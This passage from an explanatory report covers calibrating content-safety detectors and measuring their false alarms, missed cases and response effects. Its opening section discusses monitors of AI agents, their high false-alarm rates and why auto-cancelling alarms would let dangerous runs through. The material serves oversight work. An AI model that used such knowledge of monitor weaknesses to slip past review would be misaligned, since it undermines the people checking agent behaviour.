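Companies also use detectors to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms came from safe runs, depending on the combination. Dangerous runs are far more common in test sets like these than in ordinary work, so the percentage of alarms that are false would probably be much higher in everyday use.

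Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, because real and false alarms had similar scores. Yan and colleagues instead trained a program to rank the alarms so that people could first review those most likely to be false. The program starts from 40 known-safe runs per combination that did not set off the monitor, and looks for alarms that resemble them.

Those 40 runs are easy cases, whereas false alarms are safe runs that looked dangerous to the monitor. The method therefore shifts the safe examples towards the monitor's alarm threshold and avoids treating every alarm as a dangerous run during training. It then combines the rankings of several trained models. The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find.

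| Alarms reviewed | Chosen at random | Lowest monitor scores first | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12.7 | 12 | 22.7 |
| 52 | 24.4 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 | 48.7 | 50 | 65 |

The monitors' own scores were no better than chance at picking out false alarms. The new ranking was much better, but 39 of the 104 alarms it ranked most likely to be false were genuine, so a company that automatically cancelled those alarms would have ignored 39 dangerous runs. Yan and colleagues keep every alarm in force until somebody reviews it.

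A ranked queue is a good way to find mistakes to learn from, but it can't show how common mistakes are. For that, the company also needs a random sample of its flags.

### The same threshold on different conversations

A threshold that works on one set of conversations may not work on another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. On harmless prompts from a second collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. English made up 46% of the first set and 79% of the second, and the second also contained many prompts with personal details blanked out. Karne did not test which difference mattered.

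If this happened to the detector in the running example and recall stayed at 90%, precision would fall from 8% to between 2.4% and 4.3%. At 2.4%, the gentle message would do barely as much good as harm on average, and sending it for flags just above the threshold would do more harm than good.

For this reason, *Iris Content Guard* advises users to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. The model is intended only for English, so a company with users who write in other languages would need to check separately whether it works for them.

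### Running the detector silently

In a silent run, the detector scores live cases but triggers no response. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can show how many flags to expect, whether the risk scores are accurate, and whether performance differs between groups. A silent run can't show whether the response helps anyone, because nobody has received it.

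Pinterest ran a new model for deciding which posts need human review alongside the old one for three weeks before making the switch, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *PinSieve*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, notes that silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance exists. A company should therefore write down in advance what results would stop the launch. The people who check the model's silent flags also need a way to act if they come across an emergency.

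### Testing the response

The best way to test a response is to assign it at random among flagged cases. Where someone may be suicidal, withholding all help would usually be wrong, but the company can compare two kinds of help when it doesn't know which is better. Walsh and colleagues gave both groups an alert. The hospital's ethics board waived patients' consent, partly because asking for it might have prompted a conversation about suicide.

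Where randomising is not acceptable, a company can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except in how the system responded. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook hid comments whose scores for violence or incitement passed one threshold and deleted those that passed a higher one.

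Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking by its author and, in shorter threads, by other people. Authors also commented less at first, but that effect faded while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding a comment, the milder response, had no significant effect on rule-breaking or commenting. Hiding still means that fewer people see the comment, a benefit the study did not measure. The results apply only to comments near the two thresholds, which are the ones a small change in threshold would affect.

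As another alternative, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest introducing the system in different places at different times, so that the company can compare places that have it with those that don't yet.

### Changing one thing at a time

Companies often lower a threshold and soften the response in the same release, so they can't tell which change caused any improvement. The table gives the total value per million conversations (true flags × B − false flags × H) for two responses and two thresholds from the earlier examples.

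| | Higher threshold | Running example's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 15,060 | −109,800 |
| Gentle response | 27,003 | 26,010 |

A company that moved from the top left cell to the bottom right would see a large improvement. All of it would come from the gentler response, and the lower threshold would slightly reduce it. Seeing only the combined result, the company might conclude that lowering the threshold was a good idea. It could measure the two effects separately by randomly dividing its users into four groups, one for each cell.

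### Measuring what happens to both kinds of people

A trial has to track correct and mistaken flags separately. For correct flags, the company needs to know whether people got help or stopped what they were planning. For mistaken ones, it should check whether people finished what they came to do, whether they returned, and whether the flag led to anything worse.

Measuring a message's effect on outcomes takes far more data than measuring its effect on clicks. Walsh and colleagues needed only 75 patients per group to detect the difference they expected in clinicians' decisions. Suppose that 0.8% of flagged users would come to serious harm without a message. A trial would need about 5,800 flagged users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a message that halves this risk, which would require slightly more than a million conversations. If the message reduced the risk by only 17%,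 as the phone calls did in Ross and colleagues' model, the trial would need about 62,000 flagged users in each group, or more than 11 million conversations.

A response that works can also make the detector look worse, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out. Suppose the company counts a flag as correct only if a crisis follows, and all 900 real cases would have ended in a crisis without the message. If the message prevents half of these crises, precision will seem to be 4% instead of 8%, and the company might raise its threshold even though the detector is no less accurate. It can avoid this by having reviewers judge each conversation as it stood at the time of the flag.

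### Breaking the results down by group

Error rates can differ between groups, as harms do. Suppose one language accounts for a tenth of all conversations, 4% of the harmless conversations in that language set off the detector, and the base rate and recall are the same in every language.

| | True flags | False flags | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This language | 90 | 3,996 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
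| All others | 810 | 5,994 | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| Total | 900 | 9,990 | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The gentle message breaks even at 2.4%, so in this language the company should raise the threshold or find a better detector. The problem isn't visible in the overall figures.

### What appeals can and cannot show

Anyone who gets a serious response should be able to appeal, and a successful appeal should undo everything the flag set off. The company should also count appeals and record their outcomes, because they reveal kinds of mistakes it didn't think to look for. But most people who are wrongly flagged never complain. The alerts in the trial by Walsh and colleagues had a built-in comment tool, and clinicians used it in only 7% of visits. They described the alert as inappropriate for the patient in just four of the 40 comments.

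If 7% of the 9,990 harmless users in the running example appealed, the company would hear from about 700 people. If it assumed everyone else had been flagged correctly, it would estimate its precision at 94%, when the true figure is 8%.

User reports of dangerous content that the system missed are also incomplete. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of confirmed reports at Pinterest was only weakly related to how much rule-breaking content people saw.

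### Looking for the cases the detector missed

Missed cases are hard to find because they are rare. In the running example, there are 100 among 989,110 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 2,000 contains 0.2 missed cases on average, and four out of five such samples contain none. To find ten, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 conversations.

Sampling is more efficient when it is heaviest just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely. The lower threshold from the earlier table would add 20,030 flags, 50 of them real, so half of the missed cases are in the narrow band between the two thresholds. Suppose reviewers read 1,500 conversations from the band and 500 from the rest.

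| | Conversations | Missed cases | Reviewed | Found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,030 | 50 | 1,500 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| All other unflagged conversations | 969,080 | 50 | 500 | 0.03 | 1,938 |

For the same effort, reviewers find almost 19 times as many missed cases. Because the sample is deliberately lopsided, the company then has to reweight it. If a conversation had probability q of being in the sample, it stands for 1/q conversations, which is the weight in the last column. The estimated number of missed cases is

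Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is a real case and 0 if it is not. For example, 3.7 cases with a weight of 13.4 represent the 50 in the band.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. Reviewers usually find nothing among the other 500 conversations, so the estimate leaves out half of the missed cases. Occasionally they find one missed case, which adds 1,938 to the estimate. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which makes such estimates steadier but slightly biased.

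A company can make the chance of selecting a conversation rise smoothly with its score, instead of dividing conversations into two groups. Dobi and colleagues did this with posts at Pinterest and found 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts for the same number of labels as when they sampled only by how often people saw each post.

Deciding whether to lower the threshold takes much less data than estimating the total number of missed cases. To justify lowering it for the gentle message, at least one in 41 of the newly flagged conversations would have to be real cases, or about 37 of the 1,500 reviewed in the band. If reviewers found only three or four, they could safely conclude that the company should not flag the whole band.

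Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real misses they find. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the labeller wrongly marks one harmless post in 1,000, about half of the marked posts are harmless. Missed cases are rarer still, so at that error rate, reviewers who read every unflagged conversation would find the 100 real misses but also wrongly mark almost 1,000 harmless conversations. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

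The company also needs these samples to retrain its detector. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining it only on conversations it has already flagged can make its blind spots worse.

### Deciding what to change

The findings below assume the gentle message, with its break-even of one in 41.

| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one in 41 conversations just above the threshold are real | Raise the threshold |
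| More than one in 41 just below it are real, and people still read the message | Lower the threshold |
| False alarms increase after a new group of users arrives | Raise the threshold for that group until the detector improves |
| The message works the first time but not the tenth | Show it less often to the same person |
| The message does no good even the first time | Replace the message |
| Most of the harm comes from one later step, such as a call to the police | Change or remove that step |
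| Most missed cases have very low scores | Improve the detector |

Changing the threshold will not help if the message itself does no good, and lowering it slightly will not catch dangerous conversations that the detector scores as harmless. Retraining the detector may help with those conversations. It can also remove false alarms without changing the response, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

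Fixing the response before moving the threshold makes sense because a new response changes the break-even point. If B recovers once the company stops repeating its message, a threshold that looked too low may be right. The company can then compare the remaining options by net benefit, using the B and H it has measured.

The operator should also avoid resetting the threshold because of chance variation. In a sample of 410 conversations at the threshold, ten real cases would mean that the message's benefits and harms balance exactly. But even when they do balance, a sample could easily contain anywhere from five to sixteen real cases by chance. Pinterest averages its daily estimates over a week. When the average jumps, staff have the same posts labelled again before they accept that anything has changed.
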